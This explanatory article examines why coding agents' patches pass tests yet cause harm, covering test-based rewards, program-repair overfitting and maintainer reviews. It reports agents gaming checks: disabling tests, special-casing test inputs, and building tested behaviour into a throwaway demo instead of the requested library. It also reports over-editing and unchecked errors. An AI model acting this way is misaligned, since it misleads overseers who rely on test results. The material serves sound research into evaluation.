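# Damage Left by Coding Agents Whose Changes Pass the Tests

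## How coding agents are tested and trained, and what their tests miss

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository (the files that make up a software project), edits files, runs commands and submits a change with little supervision. Programmers give these agents bug reports and feature requests that they would once have handled themselves. People mostly check whether a change works by running tests, which are short programs that call a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Researchers rank coding agents by how often their changes pass, and AI developers use the same test results to train models.

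A test covers only what its author thought to check. A change can therefore pass every test and still open a security hole, break an untested feature, rewrite code unrelated to the request, or make the project harder to work on. *Collateral damage* means harm of this kind from a change that passes the tests used to judge it.

### From a request to a graded patch

A coding agent's work usually starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on a project's page. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. The model receives the text of the issue and a sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the repository in it. On each turn the model writes a command and the sandbox runs it. The output, such as a list of files or an error message, is added to the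 record that the model reads before writing the next command. Some commands search the code or open a file, and one replaces a range of lines with new text. The `submit` command ends the session. The line changes the agent has made by then are its *patch*. A patch proposed to the project for review is a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, a person who decides which changes enter the project, can merge it or turn it down.

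The usual way of grading patches comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests in those files with and without the human programmer's fix. A test that fails without the fix and passes with it is a *fail-to-pass* test, which checks the requested change. A test that passes both times is a *pass-to-pass* test, which checks that existing behaviour covered by the test still works. After further filtering, 2,294 tasks remained. Each has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task also has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

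An agent under evaluation gets the issue and the old code but not these tests, so they are called *hidden tests*. The task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes. Newer benchmarks use the same rule. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports results under it for both Python and Java projects. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) applies it to scientific software, keeps the private tests outside the agent's workspace, and evaluates models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

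### One patch, four kinds of damage

Imagine a small web application that shows visitors the reports in a folder called `reports`. A user complains that the application cannot open a report in a subfolder, such as `2026/march.txt`. An agent submits this patch, in which a minus sign marks an old line and a plus sign its replacement:

```diff
 def read_report(name):
-    path = REPORTS / Path(name).name
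+    path = Path("reports") / name
     if not path.exists():
-        return None
+        return ""
     return path.read_text()
```

The old code kept only the part of the name after the last slash, so it looked for `reports/march.txt` and found nothing. The new code uses the whole name. One fail-to-pass test requests `2026/march.txt` and now gets the right text. One pass-to-pass test requests `summary.txt`, in the main folder, and still gets it. The agent also ran a formatting tool on an unrelated file, `billing.py`, which changed the spacing and quotation marks on 140 lines. Both tests pass, so the task counts as solved.

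The patch has opened a vulnerability called path traversal. The old code cut the name down to its last part, which also kept visitors inside the folder, though nobody had documented that effect. In a file path, two dots mean "one folder up", so a visitor who requests `../settings.ini` now receives the application's settings, including any passwords in them. The tests still pass because none of them includes a malicious name.

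It has also *broken untested behaviour*. The function used to return `None`, Python's marker for "no value", when a report was missing, and the page that calls the function checks for `None` before showing a "not found" message. The function now returns an empty string, so visitors see a blank page. Behaviour that worked before a patch and fails after it is called a *regression*.

The 140 lines in `billing.py` are *unneeded edits*. The program runs exactly as before, but a reviewer has to read all 140 lines to know that, and a colleague who was halfway through changing the same file now has to reconcile the two versions.

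The remaining harm, *code that is harder to maintain*, has no symptoms when the patch is made. The whole project shares the setting `REPORTS`, which currently points to the folder `reports`, but the patch writes the folder's name directly into the function. If somebody later moves the reports and updates the setting, this function will still look in the old folder.

A more careful programmer would have kept the setting and the `None`, left `billing.py` alone, and checked that the final path is still inside the folder, but that patch would have received the same grade.

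Real benchmarks let similar errors through. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers had vetted. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to distinguish each agent's patch from the human one, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix on at least one such test. A patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be correct, so the researchers examined a sample of 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% to be certainly incorrect.

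One of their cases comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In a mode that postpones calculation, the library mistakenly rejected points with real coordinates as imaginary. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch disabled it in that mode, which removed the error but also let imaginary coordinates through.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The only test removed values from both inputs at once. An agent's patch passed it but stopped with an error when only one input had gaps. This is an unfinished fix rather than collateral damage, but the tests miss it in the same way. Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that two subsets of SWE-bench had counted as passing, some because the tests checked too little and others because the benchmark's software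 misread the test logs. The agents in both studies are old, and their error rates may not carry over to current ones, but the flaws in the grading did not depend on which agent wrote the patch.

### A reward of one or zero

Tests also shape the models themselves. In reinforcement learning a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For code, the simplest score is the test result. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, call this the common recipe for this stage of training and write it as

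$$r = T(\text{code}), \qquad T(\text{code}) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $T$ is 1 if the final code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. This is the *test-based reward*. Nothing else about the code enters the formula: neither the size of the patch nor the lines it touched.

A score of 1 means little until the training procedure has something to compare it with. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, takes the comparison from the model's other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, with a separate trained model supplying the scores; for code, the tests take that model's place. The procedure samples a group of $G$ attempts, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each attempt an *advantage*:

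$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every token (word or fragment of a word) the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

When every score is 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group passes, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each passing attempt gets $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failing one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If two attempts out of six pass, each of the two gets about +1.41 and each of the four failures gets about −0.71. The `read_report` patch above and the careful version would both get +1.41 if they were the two that passed. Within the `read_report` attempt, the command that reformatted `billing.py`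 would get the same +1.41 as the line that fixed the bug.

If all six pass, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, however clean or messy the individual patches are. When Zhan and colleagues sampled groups of six attempts from models they had not yet trained, all six passed or all six failed in 43–46% of groups.

The formula rewards a careful patch as much as a careless one, so it does not reward damage itself. Whether equal rewards are enough to make damage grow is a matter of argument and experiment.

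Actual training runs also don't follow $r = T(\text{code})$ exactly. Golubev and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for attempts that took too many steps, and discarded attempts with zero advantage. They had also used tests before reinforcement learning began. They ran the starting model (the model before the training run under study) ten times on each task, kept the 6,548 attempts whose patches passed, and trained the model to imitate them. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model solved on a single try rose from 11% to 20% after the imitation stage and to 39% after reinforcement learning. Gains of that size largely explain why developers use tests as a training signal, and nobody had to define good code beyond the tests to get them.

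### Program repair before language models

A decade earlier, researchers had seen patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem, in tools that didn't use language models. GenProg, the best known of these tools, takes a faulty program and a test suite. It deletes pieces of the program or copies them elsewhere in it, favours the variants that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

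In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's patches and found a correct one for 2 of the 105 defects. Some wrong patches had passed because their test scripts accepted any program that finished without reporting an error, whatever its output. But even among the 110 patches that did produce the right outputs on the tests, which Qi and colleagues call "plausible", 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Some plausible patches removed features that users wanted, and some introduced memory errors of a type that attackers can exploit. The researchers also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found plausible patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18. When they reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed its bad patches, it produced no patches at all,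 so the stronger tests had filtered out the wrong repairs without helping the tool find correct ones.

The same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They gathered 998 faulty versions of six small programs students had written for a beginners' course, and gave each program two independent test suites. Repair tools could use one suite to build a patch, and the researchers judged the patch with the other. A patch that passes the first and fails the second *overfits*, a term from machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples and do badly on new ones. The tools' patches often broke behaviour that the first suite covered poorly, and suites with lower coverage led to more overfitting. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break a test as to fix one. The students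 also overfitted when they repaired their own programs, and the tools did no worse.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o write both a patch and a test for each issue, then ran the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the 229 Claude patches that passed the model's own test, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o the figure was 33.0%. Some of these failures may be due to poor tests rather than poor patches, and the study does not separate the two. When the researchers let Claude revise its failing work until it passed its own test, 22 more patches passed, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. The researchers also tried showing the models the hidden tests for the requested change. Even then, among patches that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed older tests.

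None of these three studies trained a model on test results. GenProg has no model to train, and Ahmed and colleagues used their two models without further training. Searching for a patch until one passes the tests is enough to produce overfitting, so damage in a passing patch is not by itself evidence about the reward that trained the agent.

### Damage and cheating

Collateral damage also differs from cheating on the tests. A cheating version of the `read_report` patch might return the text of the March report whenever the name is exactly `2026/march.txt` and do nothing for other subfolders, or it might edit the failing test so that it always passes. Both are forms of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Ahmed and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can cause leading models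 to disable tests instead of improving the code.

When an agent cheats, the tests pass even though the requested feature, in this case support for subfolders, does not work. Collateral damage usually comes from a patch that does deliver the requested feature but also causes harm the tests do not cover. A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other. Hiding the tests makes it hard for an agent to special-case their inputs, but the code can still open `../settings.ini`. The SymPy patch is a borderline case because it silenced a check instead of repairing it. Classifying such a case requires checking whether the requested behaviour works and what else the patch changed, but not knowing what the agent intended.

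### The causal question

The cleanest way to find out whether a different reward would reduce the damage is to train two copies of one starting model on the same tasks for the same length of time. One copy's reward is $T(\text{code})$, while the other's also depends on something else, such as how many of the edited lines the fix required. Both copies then attempt the same new tasks, and the researchers count the damage in the patches that pass.

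Other comparisons are easier to make but harder to interpret. Human programmers differ from coding agents in many ways besides the reward, so comparing the two does not isolate its effect. Comparing a model before and after test-based training has a similar problem. The later model has had more training overall, and it solves harder tasks, which may require larger and riskier patches. The developer may also have already trained the starting model with reinforcement learning on tests, so it is not always a clean baseline.

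## Three explanations for damage in code that passes its tests

Researchers disagree about why coding agents leave damage that tests miss. Some blame training that rewards agents for passing tests (the *reward explanation*). Others argue that agents do not notice their own mistakes, whatever reward they were trained with (the *checking explanation*). Other findings point to the material people give an agent: a short request, a repository that already contains bad code, and the human programs the model learned from (the *inputs explanation*).

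The three explanations lead to different remedies. If the training reward is at fault, developers should train models differently. If poor checking is at fault, the same models would do far less damage with better tests and reviewers. If the inputs are at fault, users could prevent much of the damage by writing fuller instructions and cleaning up their code.

### The reward explanation

The mildest version of this explanation is that training on tests does nothing to remove a model's bad coding habits, wherever they came from. Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) write in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, the announcement of a coding model from the company Cognition, that models have no incentive to produce high-quality code when they are rewarded only for passing checks of correctness such as tests. They blame this for what programmers call "AI slop", verbose code with far too much error handling.

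Zhan and colleagues go further. They call the test-only reward the root cause of *over-editing*, which means changing more code than a correct fix requires, and of *bug hallucination*, in which a model "repairs" a program that was already correct. In their training runs both got worse under that reward. This needs explaining, since the reward formula has no term for the size of an edit. An invented group of six attempts at one task shows how it could happen:

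| Attempt | Lines edited | Tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | pass | +1 |
| B | 12 | pass | +1 |
| C | 30 | pass | +1 |
| D | 2 | fail | −1 |
| E | 4 | fail | −1 |
| F | 5 | fail | −1 |

When half the attempts in a group pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of +1 and each failing one has an advantage of −1. The passing attempts changed 15 lines on average and the failing ones fewer than 4. Suppose the training update makes each passing attempt 10% more likely and each failing one 10% less likely. The average edit then grows from 9.3 to 9.9 lines, even though the reward doesn't depend on edit size. More such updates would move the average towards 15.

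Attempt A, the clean three-line fix, is reinforced exactly as much as the 30-line rewrite. Once the model stops producing attempts like D, E and F, this task no longer affects training, and the rewrite is by then as common as the clean fix.

In one of Zhan and colleagues' runs, which used a reward that also scored the precision of the edit, all six attempts passed the tests in 51% of the groups. In about a third of those groups, the attempts differed in precision, which the tests alone would not have detected. In most of the other all-passing groups, the six fixes were identical.

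The direction of the push depends on which attempts pass. If an update changes each attempt's probability in proportion to its advantage, the average edit size changes in proportion to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(\bar{\ell}_{\text{pass}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{fail}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that passes, and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{pass}}$ and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{fail}}$ are the average numbers of lines edited in passing and failing attempts. This is an approximation, because real training adjusts parameters that all attempts share. When passing edits are larger than failing ones, edits grow. When passing edits are smaller, the same reward shrinks them. When there is no difference, the reward exerts no steady pull on size, and edits can drift either way.

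Under the reward formula, two passing patches earn equal credit whatever harm they do. The reward also reinforces damage if damaging patches pass more often than careful ones. Whether they do depends on the tasks, the tests and the model, so it has to be measured.

There are reasons to expect training to reinforce unnecessary edits. Rewriting a whole function replaces the faulty line even if the model has not identified it. An extra input check may help a patch pass a test with an unusual value, and an unnecessary check does not make an ordinary test fail. The training tasks also penalise leaving code unchanged. Every program in Zhan and colleagues' training set of more than 5,000 tasks contains a bug, so an attempt that changes nothing always fails, and it gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group passes.

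The evidence that fits this argument least well comes from the same paper. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per task from two models before training them, and found correlations between *smaller* edits and passing of 0.13 and 0.14, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Smaller edits therefore passed slightly more often, the opposite of the pattern in the invented group, plausibly because attempts that find the bug tend both to pass and to change little. By the approximation above, training should have started by shrinking edits a little. If the reward reinforces large edits, it must do so on particular tasks, or later in training after the relation has changed. The pull towards small edits may also be too weak to prevent drift.

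Some damage also appeared before the training, or without any, which is a problem for this explanation. GenProg, a repair tool that predates language models, produced harmful patches that passed the tests by search alone. And the models in Zhan and colleagues' study already changed far more code than necessary when the researchers started training them. Those models may have had earlier reinforcement learning on tests. If so, the explanation could still hold, but it would be hard to test on any model whose full training history is secret.

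Not all developers rely on tests alone. Teo and colleagues trained their model with tests, written rubrics for code quality, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a web browser. They describe this training as relatively small in scale. If models trained this way on a large scale still do as much damage, indifference to quality cannot fully explain the damage.

### The checking explanation

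In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents long series of requests on real projects without telling them which requests had failed. When an agent's earlier code had passed verification, later requests built on it went almost as well as requests built on human code. They conclude that these agents are limited by the mistakes they do not see rather than by the code they write.

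An agent typically makes a change, writes and runs some tests, and stops when they pass. But its tests are based on the same interpretation of the request as its code. In the `read_report` example, the agent decided that a missing report should produce an empty string. If it also writes a test for a missing report, that test will check for an empty string and pass. The page that depends on `None` is elsewhere in the project, and the agent may never have opened it.

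Cuadron and Gupta examined about 55,000 submissions for signs of this. Overall, 8.6% failed the hidden tests for the request. Among submissions that followed a passing run of the agent's local tests, 8.3% failed, so a passing run was almost no evidence of success. A passing run preceded 59% of the failures, and the published figures imply that it preceded about 61% of the successes.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop software features in stages, found a similar result when it compared attempts at the same stage of the same task. The work passed the hidden tests for the new feature 52.9% of the time when the agent's final self-test passed and 47.9% of the time when it failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, agents did not notice the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its actions on testing, regardless of whether the previous stage had failed.

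*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) had agents write finite element programs, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The paper then classified the agents' failures to catch their own errors. In 71 of these cases (28.5%), the code and the calculation meant to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. For example, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in a task about how metal hardens, then used the same misreading to calculate the correct answers for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

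Other agents in that study checked too narrowly or too early. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for the motion of three-dimensional elastic solids only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes, which cannot reveal errors that affect only tilted or distorted pieces. In 15 cases (6.0%), the agent changed its code after testing and submitted the new version without checking it.

Many of these failures are requests the agent did not deliver, which is a different problem from collateral damage. The argument still applies, because an agent that misjudges what the user asked for has even less information about behaviour the user never mentioned. In its strongest form, the checking explanation implies that the reward matters little, because a model with the same training would do little damage if it could check its work properly or if somebody else checked it and reported back.

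This explanation doesn't fit unneeded edits well, because the agent can see them. A single command would list every line it changed, including all 140 in `billing.py`. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) found that neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably led to smaller edits. If agents over-edited because they failed to notice the extra changes, we would expect both to help.

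Agents can also recognise some serious mistakes when asked. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents that had just written vulnerable code whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. But when Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether a finished implementation was correct, the agents were right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

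The two figures measure different things. Sun and colleagues counted only reviews of code with a known flaw, so false alarms about sound code did not count against an agent, although a vague warning did not count as a success. The flaws were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it. A careful reader can often find those by reading the code, but whether a function does what a user wanted may depend on facts that are not in the code. So agents may be able to detect some kinds of damage and not others. For the kinds they can detect, the checking explanation still has to account for why they don't look before submitting.

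Outside checks are also limited, because an agent may work towards the check. *Building to the Test*, a study from June 2026, asked agents for a software library, meaning code for other programs to use. Agents that could not consult the grading tests built too little of the library, while those that could consult them passed by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. The study attributes this to a disposition, not to a lack of ability. The behaviour is closer to cheating than to collateral damage, but it is a reason not to assume that a check will improve anything beyond what it covers.

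### The inputs explanation

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a review, so METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. It thought it likely that better prompting and elicitation (getting a model to perform at its best) could solve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards.

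A typical request leaves out a great deal. The user who complained about subfolders did not mention `None`, the shared setting `REPORTS`, or the colleague who was halfway through changing `billing.py`. Somebody who had worked on the project for a few months would know these things, but the agent knows only what the request contains and what it happens to read in the repository.

Adding a few words to a prompt can reduce unnecessary edits. Zhu and colleagues gave models short functions with a small bug and a plain request that ended "Fix and complete my function." They then added a clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. Excess editing fell by about a third, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The clause contained no information about the bug, so the models must already have been able to make smaller edits. The researchers suggest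 that the clause led the models to treat the existing code as something to preserve rather than improve.

Agents also read the repository to learn how a project does things, and maintainers want them to, because a patch that ignores local conventions creates work for everyone else. But those conventions may be unsafe. If every other function in the web application opened files without checking the folder, an agent that followed the local style would introduce path traversal again. Sun and colleagues gave agents the same task beside either secure or insecure code, and the code the agents wrote was less secure when the existing code was insecure. When asked why, the agents cited similar vulnerable code 76.5% of the time. Agents' explanations of their own behavior may be wrong, but the comparison between the two settings does not depend on those explanations.

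Another possible explanation is the training data. A language model learns to program largely from code that people wrote, including code with missing checks and careless rewrites. People also leave damage when they rely on tests. The students in Smith and colleagues' experiment overfitted their tests when they repaired their own programs. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches they reviewed, although the projects had originally merged all of them. Some of those rejections reflect differences of taste between maintainers. Still, if human code contains the same faults, a model that imitates it will tend to reproduce them, whatever behavior is rewarded later in training. This explanation is the hardest to test, because a model that had seen no human code would barely be able to program.

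Models behave very differently even when given the same request and repository, so neither can explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models an identical function with a one-line bug. Among the models that fixed it in all five tries, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines. The models' training must account for much of that spread. The cause could be the training data, which would still fit the inputs explanation, but it could equally be the reward.

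Instructions do not always prevent this damage. Zhan and colleagues prompted the model to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits, but its edits still grew during training with a reward based only on tests. Sun and colleagues found that security warnings reduced the copying of vulnerabilities but did not end it.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition whose tasks combine a deliberately short description with the project's own guidelines on testing, formatting and style. FrontierCode grades the scope and quality of a patch as well as its correctness. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. An attempt gets zero if it violates any requirement that a maintainer would insist on, including correctness, so the score doesn't measure quality alone.

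Guidelines can miss some problems, as one of their tasks shows. The task was to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()`, which the project should use for every warning it prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to standard error, where the function also writes. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will end up there.

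A longer prompt could have ruled out this shortcut only if whoever wrote it had thought of the shortcut in advance, and tests have the same weakness. The inputs explanation is most convincing for problems like over-editing, where a general request for restraint is enough, and least convincing for mistakes that someone would have to foresee individually.

### Where the explanations overlap

The reward may itself cause poor checking. Suppose an agent searches the project for every use of `read_report` before submitting one attempt but not another. If both attempts pass the tests, they get the same advantage. A penalty for taking too many steps, like the one Golubev and colleagues used, could even give the careful attempt a lower advantage. Cuadron and Gupta ask developers to prioritize certifying work as much as doing it, and changing the reward is one way to do that.

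*ExecCritic* (2026) trains this ability directly. A model reads an issue and writes a test for it, and the training program runs that test on a set of correct and incorrect candidate patches. The test is scored on the share of correct patches that pass it and the share of incorrect patches that fail it. A test that accepts every patch gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a test that rejects every patch gets the reverse, so the model must write tests that distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones to do well on both. If such training reduced collateral damage, it would support the checking explanation, because better checks had helped, and also the reward explanation, because the old reward had never encouraged such checks.

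The reward and the inputs are just as hard to separate in bug hallucination. If some of the programs in Zhan and colleagues' training set were already correct, the same test-based reward would give full marks both to leaving them unchanged and to rewriting them needlessly, as long as they still passed. Adding correct programs would therefore remove the penalty for leaving correct code alone, but would not reward it more than a needless rewrite. Whether the original problem is a fault in the reward or in the data is partly a matter of wording.

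Feedback and instructions overlap because both can supply a missing fact. A sentence in the request about `None` would have prevented the blank page, and so would a message after the first attempt that the "not found" page had stopped working. An agent that succeeds after such a message may have needed the information rather than a better ability to check. Cuadron and Gupta largely avoid this problem in one of their experiments by telling the agent only that verification has failed, so the agent still has to find the mistake.

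### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations imply different results for five things researchers can measure. The table shows each explanation on its own, without the combinations just described.

| | Reward explanation | Checking explanation | Inputs explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Damage persists or grows while the reward stays the same | Damage falls as models get better at checking | Damage persists wherever requests and existing code are poor |
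| Explicit instructions | Some help, but trained habits return | Little help with mistakes the agent cannot detect | Large and consistent help |
| Outside feedback | Agents repair the reported fault, and their next patches are no cleaner | Most damage disappears | Helps as far as it adds missing information |
| Human baselines | People do less damage than agents on the same tasks | People who can check more thoroughly do less damage | People with the same request and code do similar damage |
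| Changed reward | Damage falls even with the same tasks and prompts | Damage falls only if the new reward improves checking | Little change unless tasks, prompts or data change too |

Comparing larger and smaller models is informative only when little else differs between them. A newer, larger model usually also has different training data and a different reward. Comparing sizes within one model family is a better test, and counting each kind of damage separately helps. Better checking should first reduce broken behaviour and vulnerabilities, since an agent is most likely to overlook those mistakes. It should do much less to reduce edits that the agent could already see.

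The instruction "Return `None` when the report is missing" gives the agent a fact about the project, whereas "change only what is necessary" is only a request for care. If the general request works, the agent was already able to do better but didn't by default. That is evidence against the checking explanation for that kind of damage, but it doesn't settle whether the default came from the reward or from human code.

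Comparing agents with people is the weakest of the five tests, because people differ from agents in many ways besides the reward. METR warns that its study did not compare the two under equal conditions. A difference in how much damage they leave is consistent with all three explanations. Equal damage under equal conditions would be more informative, because it would weaken the case that test-based training makes agents careless.

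Changing the reward is the most direct test, but a successful remedy does not identify the original cause. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to make smaller edits, but its habit of making larger ones could still have come from human code. Researchers can learn more by training one copy of a model on tests alone and another on a modified reward, then comparing both with the starting model. If the test-only copy does more damage than the starting model, that suggests the reward reinforced the damage, although the extra training could have contributed in other ways. If the test-only copy and the starting model do equal damage and the copy with the modified reward does less, the test-based reward left the model's existing tendency to do damage unchanged.

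## How maintainers judge code that passes its tests

Test scores don't measure this damage, so some researchers have asked maintainers to judge the patches instead. A maintainer reads the code and may reject a working patch because of an unneeded edit or a hard-coded folder name.

### From a small trial to a blind review

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, was a small trial of this approach. METR picked 18 issues that human programmers had resolved in an average of 1.3 hours, all from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the issues without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them, plus or minus 19 points. METR threw out attempts where the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

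The researchers then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged unchanged. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and two were verbose, brittle or hard to read. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

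Most of these faults were about as common in patches that failed the tests as in patches that passed. Formatting or type problems, for example, appeared in 73% of the failing patches and 75% of the passing ones. If that held in a larger sample, a maintainer could learn very little about the rest of a patch from a passing result. But four passing patches are far too few to establish this, and the reviewers were METR's own staff, judging patches to projects with unusually strict standards.

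For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). All three projects are part of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR took patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues from existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Those models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the results describe agents several generations old.

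The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state when each issue arose. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, although a patch's style may sometimes have revealed the author. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR deleted the debugging files the agents had left behind and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the fault that all four passing patches in the earlier study shared. But the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks on the old code, and the agents couldn't respond to reviews.

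METR had also mixed in 47 human patches that had already been merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for these differences in judgement, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of the issues therefore has an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

On this scale, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers, with a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap may be slightly too large, because maintainers could have recognised some human patches from their project's history and accepted them more readily, which would have lowered the models' adjusted scores.

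The gap remains when nearly mergeable patches count as successes, so pickiness about small details doesn't explain it. The maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. About 85% of the human patches met this standard.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether their gaps reflect a demanding project or a demanding reviewer.

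The gap includes more than collateral damage. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example verbose or out of line with the project's standards. Only the last two reasons count as collateral damage. The form had no separate category for security, so a maintainer who noticed a vulnerability would have had to file it under another reason, and one who missed it may have accepted the patch.

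### Whether better models leave less damage

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that had not properly fixed the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many attempts that would previously have failed, but those patches still fell short on code quality alone, so the share that maintainers accepted barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

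GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models, even though it passed the tests about as often as the best of them. The maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5, 60 from Claude Opus 4 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that do equally well on tests can therefore leave maintainers quite different amounts of work. This difference fits the reward explanation, but tracing it to the reward would require the models' training histories.

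METR also estimated that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, which is weak evidence of a difference. When METR kept only models that had been state of the art on release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between the two scores appeared to narrow over time in scikit-learn but widened in the other two projects.

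Even if the gap were clearly widening, that would not show that newer models write worse patches. Suppose maintainers always reject half of the patches that pass. A model that passes 30% of the tasks then has a gap of 15 points, and a model that passes 70% has a gap of 35, although their passing patches are equally good. The share of passing patches that maintainers accept is a better measure of whether damage is shrinking. METR's appendix reports that this share was lower for agent patches than for human patches, but it covers only 30 to 63 patches per model, too few to establish a trend.

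In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests overstate this length by a large factor. It is not confident about how the two figures change over time, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

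Having maintainers review every new model's patches is slow and expensive. FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, instead has maintainers write down their requirements once, so that software can apply them to any number of patches. Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 developers from 36 open-source projects, each of whom spent over 40 hours on a single task. The first version had 150 tasks. The 100 hardest make up its *Main* set, and the 50 hardest make up *Diamond*.

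Each task has a list of criteria. Some are *blockers*, which a maintainer would insist on, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. A patch that meets every blocker gets a weighted total of all the criteria it meets, including non-blocking ones such as readability.

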